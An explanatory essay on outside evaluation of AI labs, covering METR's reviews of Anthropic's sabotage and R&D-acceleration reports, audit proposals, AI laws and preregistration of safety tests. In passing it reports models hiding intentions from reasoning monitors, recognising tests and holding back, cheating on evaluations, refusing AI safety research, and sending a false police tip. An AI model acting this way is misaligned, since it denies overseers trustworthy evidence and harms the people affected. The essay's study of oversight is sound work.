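METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the models' written reasoning, which Anthropic monitors for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still having them. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its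 report.

METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare those answers with what staff believed. It had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, but interviewing one volunteer is a weak safeguard against a company that sets out to mislead. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models.

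An early draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant. Some of the final issues were new, so Anthropic had resolved more than 11 of the original 23. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might act on bad intentions "instinctively", without reasoning about them in words, in which case reading the model's reasoning would not reveal them.

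METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had redacted five passages and marked each with a footnote. METR found Anthropic's reasons for the redactions broadly accurate, but noted that one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. It also thought Anthropic could safely have published part of another passage.

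METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but with two major reservations. The model might have recognised that Anthropic was testing it, which would weaken the evidence of its good behaviour. Anthropic's main evidence that the model was not capable enough to be dangerous was a small survey of its own employees. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

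Anthropic also told METR privately that one set of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but more inclined to expect undetected mistakes elsewhere in the report. People who read only Anthropic's report would not have known to make either adjustment.

METR (2026) was harsher in its next review, in May, writing that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. The report again relied on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, much of the report's other evidence was not public. Anthropic had left this material out altogether, so there were no marked redactions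 to assess.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, again addressed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faster progress leaves less time to test each model before a more capable one replaces it. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research substantially, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

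In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

The public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, and it matched Anthropic's best guess. But readers could not tell from it that the company thought the claim might be wrong. An outsider could learn this only by comparing the public and private versions, which is a strong reason to give evaluators the private one.

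### The assessment with most of the best evidence missing

On the same day in November, METR published a much larger study of the same question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers.

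METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The main evidence it could publish was an index combining many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

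Someone with only those figures could reasonably think the acceleration was small. METR was more confident because it had seen more, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster.

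METR had negotiated the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and shared its main conclusions freely. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic about the acceleration. This is an improvement if METR is competent and has less reason than Anthropic to slant its conclusions, so METR's own independence becomes more important.

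One way to reduce this dependence is to show the full evidence to somebody else. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but urged Congress to demand the unredacted version.

### Checks by trustees, governments and evaluators' own rules

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal body, could order such a check. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint most of its board. If the Trust required an outside review, which it had not done by August, the managers who wrote a safety report would no longer decide whether anyone checked it. The check would be stronger if the Trust also chose the reviewer and received the unredacted findings. Outsiders may still see the Trust as part of Anthropic, and its power to order a review will do little to reassure them if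 it never uses it.

Government institutes do not depend on labs for business, and they can draw on secret knowledge about weapons that no private evaluator has. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models through voluntary agreements with the companies. These tests can reveal behaviour that matters to the developer. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic noted that earlier models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in the British institute's tests. But the institute cannot insist on access, as the White House's request to withhold new models showed. Governments may also hesitate to embarrass an industry they want to attract.

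The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A shared standard helps a small evaluator turn down bad terms, because the company will find it harder to get them accepted by a rival evaluator. This works only if most evaluators follow the standard, and no law requires companies to hire one that does.

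### Two proposals for regular audits

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a more formal system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, how it makes safety decisions, and models it uses only internally. They would look for misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. An audit would expire automatically once its main assumptions no longer held, which suits an industry that replaces its models every few months.

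The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all developers of the most capable AI.
- **Level 2** requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. It is their near-term goal for the leading companies.
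- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and an oversight body modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, so their employers could gain from more auditing. Evaluators should therefore not decide how much auditing the law requires, though their interest in the outcome does not make the proposal wrong.

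Homewood and colleagues had made a narrower proposal in 2025. They suggested that an outsider check whether a company follows its own safety framework, the document in which it promises what it will do as its models become more dangerous. They call this a compliance review and distinguish it from a review of whether the framework is good enough. For each design choice, they describe several versions, from minimal to comprehensive:

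| Design choice | Minimal version | Comprehensive version |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | One of those firms, with experts in the field |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company intends to govern itself | Those documents, plus internal procedures, evidence of how staff apply them, and technical systems |
| Method | Compare conduct with the framework as written | Turn the framework into a detailed list of controls and check each one |
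| Publication | Acknowledge that a review took place | Publish a summary and give details privately to key stakeholders |
| If the company falls short | Delay nothing | Delay certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months |

The public would learn almost nothing from the minimal version, since a company that failed its review could still announce that it had been reviewed. Even the comprehensive version could give a clean result to a company that made weak promises and kept them. But it would have a clear standard to apply, because experts who disagree about whether a risk is low should usually still agree on whether a company ran a test it had promised to run.

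### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the most direct American law on the subject. It forbids developers of the most capable models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

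SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new model, and to say how far outside evaluators took part. A company may redact secrets from these documents, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the redactions were honest.

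The statement "Not yet by a factor of 2" would probably not break this law. It would have to be materially misleading about catastrophic risk, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. The law is better suited to a case like that of Harrow, an invented company that published a reassuring score and hid an alarming one.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers to its formal requests. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already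 shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Signatories send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

Neither law requires every leading company to pass an outside audit before releasing a model, despite the strong public support for independent safety standards.

### Objections to relying on outside evaluators

Gyges argues that METR has no real authority because Anthropic can end its access whenever it likes. Fear of losing access could make an evaluator cautious even if no one threatens it. METR's record offers some evidence against this. It said publicly in May that an Anthropic report did not support its own conclusion, and by August it had far deeper access. But this is only one relationship, and Anthropic was under public pressure to accept more scrutiny. A fixed-term contract that let the evaluator announce if its access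 ended early would discourage retaliation, but only a legal duty to grant access would prevent it.

There are also very few evaluators. METR lists past partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, works with the British institute and advises the EU's AI Office. A serious flaw in METR's work could affect what several companies and governments believe. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its accounts for public AI models and in May attackers probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR disclosed these attacks and the mistake in its time horizons, but nobody outside routinely inspects it. The remedy is to have a second team repeat a random sample of its work and to train more evaluators, even if some are less skilled at first.

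A favourable review can also make a company look safer than the evidence warrants. Suppose one in ten company safety reports contains a serious misstatement, a light review catches 30% of these and a deep one 80%, and neither raises false alarms. A clean light review then lowers the chance of a misstatement from 10% to 7.2%, while a clean deep one lowers it to 2.2%. If the public cannot tell the two apart, the company with the light review gets credit it has not earned. METR recognised this danger early on, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. Labels such as the assurance levels would help if journalists and customers learned what they mean.

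The need for secrecy is the hardest objection to answer because it is sometimes valid. Publishing a method that speeds up AI research could help a less careful developer, and METR thought the redactions in the first two reports struck a reasonable balance. But good reasons to withhold evidence from the public don't justify withholding it from every outsider. A regulator or a second evaluator could read the full text of METR's November assessment in a secure room and report whether they agreed with its conclusions.

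### Scoring METR's November assessment

The table scores METR's November assessment of Anthropic from 0 to 2 on each of the choices discussed above. The scores are judgements, and the choices are not equally important.

| Choice | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Who selected the evaluator | Anthropic agreed to work with METR; no outside body assigned it | 0 |
| Who paid | METR took no payment but accepted free tokens | 1 |
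| Access | Eleven weeks, about fifteen interviews and extensive internal data | 2 |
| Control over publication | METR shared its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence | 1 |
| Declaring redactions | METR disclosed them and said which findings they affected | 2 |
| Who checks the evaluator | METR reports its own mistakes; no outside body inspects its work | 0 |

The total is 6 out of 12. Anthropic could raise the publication score by redacting less, or by letting a second evaluator read what it removed. It cannot raise either of the two zero scores alone, because any body it created to assign or inspect evaluators would also depend on Anthropic. Raising those scores requires a regulator, or several companies acting together.

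## Preregistering a safety evaluation

An outside evaluator with full access and no financial ties can still produce a misleading result by deciding how to analyse a test after seeing the scores. Preregistration limits this by having evaluators record a dated plan of the design, analysis and decision rule before they see any results. Readers can then compare the published report with the plan.

### How choosing afterwards produces false results

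Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers test it with a method that wrongly finds an effect 5% of the time. If they try ten independent analyses, the chance that all ten correctly find nothing is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one false finding is about 40%. If they publish only a false finding, readers will assume that the risk of error was 5%.

The same freedom can make a dangerous model look safe. In the earlier example, an unsafe model had a 10% chance of passing the safety test. If the developer runs ten independent versions of the test and reports only the best result, an unsafe model has a 65% chance of passing at least once. A reader who initially put the chance that the model was unsafe at 20% should then lower it only to 14% after a reported pass, compared with 2.6% with a single test.

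Analyses of the same data are seldom independent, so ten of them usually carry less risk than these figures suggest. But AI evaluators have far more than ten to choose from. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated experiments on anchoring, the tendency to be drawn towards a number one has just seen, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported that language models anchor much as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they do the reverse. Running another version of an experiment on a language model takes seconds and costs pennies, while a psychologist would have to recruit more volunteers.

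Evaluators can bias a result without being dishonest. They have good reason to look for a mistake when a score surprises them, but they may look less hard when they expected the score. An evaluator who decided how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating only after seeing the three possible scores could have reported whichever was most convenient.

Choices like these are one reason published findings fail to replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018 and confirmed 151 of them (55%).

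### Plans, registered reports and thresholds

Researchers usually upload a preregistration to a public registry. Nobody has to approve it, and the researchers may still decide not to publish what they find.

A registered report closes both gaps. Reviewers judge the plan before the study begins, and if they accept it, the journal commits to publishing the result whatever it is. Ritchie's *Rebuilding After the Replication Crisis* reports that more than 300 journals offered this option, but few scientists had used it.

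AI companies' risk thresholds are also advance commitments, but they rarely specify how many attempts the model gets, which tools it has or which runs count. A company could therefore keep its threshold but choose, after seeing the scores, a version of the test on which the model scores below it. Anthropic comes closer to preregistration when it states which scores it would consider notable, but readers who first see those scores beside the results have no proof that Anthropic chose them beforehand.

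### Evidence from heart trials and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart and artery disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

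In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a measure of heart disease other than the main outcome. Without registration, they could have named that measure as the main outcome afterwards, and almost half of the trials could have looked successful. Nearly a quarter of the earlier papers did not specify a main outcome.

Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations for the fall. Researchers used placebos about as often in both periods, so tougher comparisons do not account for it. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely.

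Many of the earlier trials also had easier goals, such as lowering blood pressure or slowing the narrowing of arteries, but the share of trials that found a benefit still falls when these are excluded. Among the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list whose main outcome was death or illness, 7 of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Routine care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing and running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the fall, because the sample is small and many things changed around 2000.

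Psychology shows a similar gap. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The 96% is hard to believe, since psychologists would have to be right almost always and almost never miss a real effect. But researchers chose which format to use. They may prefer registered reports for risky ideas or for repeating findings they already doubt, and either habit would lower the share of positive results among them.

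Preregistration without advance review has a weaker record. Researchers who matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones found almost the same share of positive results, 69% and 68%, although the preregistered studies had a larger median sample, 216 participants instead of 116. The results may differ from those of registered reports because journals could still reject preregistered studies with dull results. If so, an AI company that wants its plan to be credible needs an outsider to approve it and a commitment to publish the result.

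These studies count positive results, which are the convenient ones in medicine and psychology. In a test for dangerous abilities, the convenient result is usually that the model couldn't do the task. If preregistration works for these tests, companies should report more alarming scores than before.

### Registered plans that researchers did not follow

Registration does not stop researchers from later changing which outcomes they report. The COMPare project, led by the British doctor Ben Goldacre, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks against its original plan. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, researchers had added about five outcomes per trial without telling readers. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters.

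The plans made the switching detectable, but only to someone who compared each plan with the finished paper. Ritchie points out that researchers can also write a plan so vague that almost any analysis would fit it.

Even leading advocates of preregistration have misreported their own preregistrations. In *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) credited rigorous methods, including preregistration and large samples, with making new findings replicate unusually well. They reported a replication rate of 86% across 16 findings, compared with 30% to 70% in some other analyses, according to the news story *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*. One author ran the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration.

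The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, citing a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", which the researchers had said were preregistered. The journal also said the researchers had selected outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, quotes the notice in her blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. She had also searched the project's public files for the pilot study plans that the researchers said existed, and found only a handful.

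Readers had accepted the word "preregistered" without checking until critics opened those files. An AI company that calls an evaluation preregistered should link to the plan, and someone outside the company should compare the plan with the report.

### Proposals for AI evaluations

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard, developed with 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, for what companies should report about tests of chemical and biological dangers. Under the standard, a company should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. It should also state which results would have overturned its conclusion, called falsification conditions, and whether it registered those conditions in advance.

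A company could meet that last requirement by admitting that it had registered nothing. A reader who knows that no plan existed can then discount the result. The standard covers the quality of reporting, so a company can also follow it closely while describing a poor test. If some details might help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company show them to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report.

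*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a six-phase procedure for the whole evaluation, from setting goals, through design and planning, to collecting data, analysing it and drawing conclusions. Evaluators register their plan at the end of the third phase, before the main data collection. They can publish it or show it only to a review board. They may depart from the plan or explore the data as long as they disclose it, and they explain every departure in the final phase.

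Carro and colleagues illustrate the procedure with one hypothetical case and five existing studies, to which they applied it retrospectively. The cases suggest that the procedure can fit many kinds of evaluation, but they provide no evidence that it makes results more accurate.

Vaccaro's template for experiments on the behaviour of AI agents covers settings in more detail. Researchers using it record the exact model version, the full wording of every prompt, the limits on time and retries, and how they will handle refused or garbled answers. If another language model grades the results, they record its version and instructions too. They also disclose their pilot tests. Trying 15 prompts and registering the one that worked is often legitimate, but readers should know about the other 14, because the chosen prompt may have worked by chance.

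*Evaluation Cards* (2026) also includes a useful field for the score the evaluators expected. An evaluator who predicted 0.30 and got 0.85 would find it awkward to call the result unremarkable.

Few published studies of AI contain this much detail. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found that only 18.4% of the papers they read in full gave the date of testing. Among papers on models that can reason before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on. Filling in a plan need not be a great burden, though. In a small trial described in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), six PhD students used a similar procedure on a machine-learning problem, and five saw clear value in it.

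### A preregistered study of safety scores

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used preregistration in a large experiment on whether models' scores on safety benchmarks stay the same when a scaffold is present. A scaffold is software around a model that lets it work in steps or divides a job among several copies. Real products may use one, but testers often send a model a question without one and grade its reply.

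The main experiment tested six leading models on four benchmarks, which covered bias, false beliefs, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers across all models.

Two of the scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. With so many answers, these small drops were statistically significant, so a researcher without a plan could have announced that both scaffolds make models less safe. But Gringras had decided in advance to treat scores within two points of each other as equivalent, and both drops fell inside that margin.

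The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the average score by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). It splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. It often dropped the multiple-choice options, so the copies were answering a different kind of question.

This led Gringras to run a further experiment on question format. Changing the same items from multiple choice to open-ended moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks. The two formats also used different grading methods, so the gap does not show that the models themselves became safer or more dangerous. Gringras fixed the design before collecting the new data, but labelled the experiment exploratory because the idea came from the earlier results.

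The averages hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company could therefore preregister a careful test of the bare model and still learn little about how safe its product is.

After registering the plan, Gringras realised that it contained a basic mistake, because the questions chosen to test sycophancy did not test a safety property. Gringras added a different sycophancy benchmark in an addendum and kept the original questions as a comparison. Because the addendum discloses the change, readers can ask how much Gringras knew when making it.

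Preregistration also did not remove the risk of bias from using Claude Opus 4.6 both as the main model for building the testing software and as one of the six models tested. Excluding Opus 4.6 did not overturn the map-reduce result, but Gringras acknowledges that subtler bias could remain and has released the code so that an independent team can repeat the work with software built by a different model.

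### A sample preregistration

The invented company Harrow might register the following plan for a test of hacking ability. All the details are made up.

| Item | Harrow's commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | Working alone, the model takes control of a simulated small-business network in fewer than 1% of attempts |
| Model version | The exact version that Harrow intends to release, but without its safeguards |
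| Tools and effort | A command line and common hacking software; no internet access; the highest reasoning setting; up to 12 hours per run; instructions attached word for word |
| Pilot tests | 40 runs on ten other networks, with four sets of instructions; Harrow registers the set that got furthest |
| Number of runs | 300, each on a different network that an outside evaluator creates and keeps secret from Harrow |
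| Expected result | No successes |
| Scoring | A run succeeds if the model reads a secret file on the main server; two reviewers read the transcript of every apparent success and of 50 random failures |
| Cheating | If the model gets the file through a fault in the test software, the evaluator fixes the fault and repeats the run; if a repeat is impossible, the run counts as a success |
| Exclusions | Only runs in which the test software crashes; the evaluator repeats them and publishes how many there were |
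| Inconclusive result | The model refuses in more than three runs, or reviewers find clear signs that it held back |
| Threshold | One success |
| Decision | With no successes, Harrow may release the model with its usual protections; after a success or an inconclusive result, it must first add stricter ones |
| Changes to the model | Any change after testing means repeating all 300 runs |
| Dated copy | The evaluator and a government institute hold the full plan; a public registry holds a version without the network designs |
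| Publication | The evaluator publishes the result within 30 days, whatever it is |

When a model cheats on a run, the evaluator closes the shortcut it used and repeats the run, because counting the run as a failure could make the model look weaker than it is, as it would have for Claude Opus 4.8 on Cybench.

An inconclusive result leads to stricter protections because otherwise Harrow could benefit from a badly run test.

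Harrow should not hold the only copy of the plan, since it could write several and later produce whichever one fitted the results. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, can prove that nobody has altered a plan since a certain date, but not that no other plans exist or that the company had not already run the test. In this example, the evaluator can confirm that the plan came before the test because it controls the 300 networks.

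### What 300 clean runs can rule out

Suppose that the model fails in all 300 runs. If its true chance of success is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 5% gives the upper bound:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

In other words, if the model could succeed in 1% of attempts or more, a perfectly clean result would have happened no more than 5% of the time. The same formula shows how easily the test could miss a lower rate of success:

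| True success rate | Chance of no successes in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

A 1% break-in rate may still be dangerous, because attackers who made 100,000 attempts would succeed 1,000 times. Lowering the upper bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a break-in.

The calculation also depends on the runs being independent. If Harrow used only 30 networks and tried each one ten times, the ten attempts on a network might nearly always succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the test would be equivalent to 30 independent runs, and the upper bound would rise to 9.5%.

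Even 300 independent runs cover only the situations they sample. They would not show how the model performs on a hospital's network, with better hacking tools or with an experienced criminal guiding it. They would also be misleading if the model recognised the test and held back in ways the reviewers missed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the general point that a test needs enough trials, but its cases must also resemble real use, and success on them must carry over to cases outside the test.

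Kaur argues that better attacks are more useful than longer lists of questions when the danger is rare. For example, a team of testers might be able to draw harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If one attempt by that team found nothing, it would be as strong evidence that the model is acceptable as a clean score on about 4,400 fixed prompts in a test that has to distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from half that rate. The team's figures are illustrative, and real evaluators seldom know how well their attacks separate dangerous models from acceptable ones. To estimate this, a plan could include trial attacks on models whose weaknesses they already know.

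### If the model changes before release

Companies adjust their models until shortly before release, so a plan may name a version that customers never use. Harrow's rule of repeating everything is clear but takes a lot of work. A plan could instead specify a smaller set of runs to repeat after each change, and how much the results must differ before the full test is needed. If Harrow releases a changed model without either kind of retest, it should say that the result is for an earlier version. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring for changes that would invalidate an audit's conclusions.

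Because new models come out often, outside researchers can preregister an evaluation and then run it on models released later. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a study that began with 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On 25 March 2026 the researchers registered their data, 11 configurations, rules for excluding answers and criteria for which future models would qualify. They then tested the six qualifying models that came out later. They could not have tried their analysis on those models before registering it, because the models did not yet exist.

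A government institute could register a test for future models in the same way, as long as it kept the questions private.

### Dangers that nobody planned to look for

Evaluators cannot preregister a test for a danger they have not thought of. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic found out only by searching old records. A company that looked only for what it had preregistered would miss such cases.

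Preregistration allows unplanned tests, but evaluators have to label the findings as exploratory. That label should not delay a response. If testers can repeatedly get a model to give working instructions for a weapon, they have shown that it can do so, whether or not they planned the test.

Testers who try 5,000 prompts and publish the five worst answers have not shown how often the model gives such answers. To estimate that rate, they can preregister a second test on new prompts. Preregistration matters most when a company wants to claim that a danger is rare or absent, because running many tests and discarding many of the results can make that claim look stronger than it is.

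### Plans that anyone could pass

Preregistering a weak test does not make it more demanding, so a company can follow its plan exactly and still prove very little. Harrow could choose networks that are unusually hard to attack, limit each run to ten minutes or set a threshold that no current model could reach. It could also cut the number of runs from 300 to 30, which would give a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts a 74% chance of passing.

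The remedy is to have outsiders review the plan before testing starts, as journals do with registered reports. Brundage and colleagues go further and argue that auditors should be able to set the criteria themselves. Carro and colleagues describe another benefit of review. A company might secretly run a test, see that the result is good and then "preregister" the test. If reviewers require even a small change to the plan, the finished test no longer matches it, and the company has to run the test again.

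Reviewers should also ask for evidence that the test can detect the ability it is meant to measure. Before testing the model, Harrow could ask skilled human hackers to attack 20 similar networks under the same time limit. If none of them got in, the model's failure would be weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

Finally, the report should state how likely the test was to catch a dangerous model. If the model succeeds in 1% of attempts, the chance of catching it is 95% with 300 runs and 26% with 30. People in the trust experiments gave credit for reforms that nobody had yet carried out, so without this figure, a company could earn as much credit for planning 30 runs as for planning 300.

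## Opening the data without spoiling the test

Readers can hold an evaluator to a preregistered plan only if they can see what the evaluator did. Publishing everything would show them, but it could also cause contamination or spread hazardous instructions. The gains and risks differ from file to file:

| What evaluators could open | What outsiders could then detect | Harm that release could do |
|---|---|---|
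| Tasks and reference answers | Confusing instructions, wrong answers, and tasks that do not match the test's name | Contamination; hazardous content in weapons tests |
| Scoring code | Correct work marked wrong, and loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work | Developers can train a model to satisfy the grader |
| Transcripts | Cheating, refusals, and signs that the model recognised the test or held back | Contamination, dangerous instructions, personal data, and reasoning that competitors could copy |
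| Score for every run | Missing runs, and results that depend on a few tasks | Usually small; in a weapons test, scores may show which steps the model helps with most |
| Analysis code | Mistakes in formulas, and departures from the published method | Very small |
| Corrections log | Repeated mistakes, and unexplained changes to old results | Very small, unless an entry describes a security hole that is still open |

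Releasing analysis code takes little effort and often reveals problems. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 papers from a leading machine-learning conference with their code. The agent could retrieve code for only 87 of the papers, and it reported 609 discrepancies in those. Most were either missing code or, as with METR's mistaken penalty, code that did something different from what was described. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 10% to be wrong or trivial. Discrepancies do not necessarily make a paper's conclusion false, but volunteer reviewers rarely have time to look for them.

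### What outsiders found in METR's data

METR publishes its analysis code and run data but keeps most of its tasks private. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page has a dated list of updates, which includes the March 2026 correction. In May 2026 the page also listed three recent models that had no published time horizon. Lists like these make it harder to drop an awkward result without readers noticing.

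Outsiders have used the material to criticise METR's conclusions. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from December 2025, found that only 14 tasks would take a person between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models had progressed that year. The task descriptions were public, and many of the tasks involved hacking contests or machine learning. A lab could therefore raise its models' time horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally.

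The post also argued that the neat relationship between task length and success came mainly from tasks lasting under a minute. Another reader reran METR's analysis without those tasks and found nearly the same slope, although task length explained about 51% of the variation in success, down from 83%. Because the data was open, one outsider could test another's criticism within the same discussion.

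A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that a different curve still produced an exponential trend. A co-author of METR's original study agreed that the number of tasks was a serious limitation. In a longer answer that METR published, the co-author wrote that Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon might be 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. The co-author still defended the long-run trend, which depends much less on any one model.

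More formal reanalyses followed. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that a tenfold increase in human time always adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

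The human times are uncertain too. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for this uncertainty and found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were less stable, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also argues that METR's figures may be too low, because people often fail long tasks too, yet METR holds models to the same success rate at every task length.

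If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, that might change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. Records of individual contractors' performance are personal, but METR could replace names with code numbers and give skill levels in broad bands.

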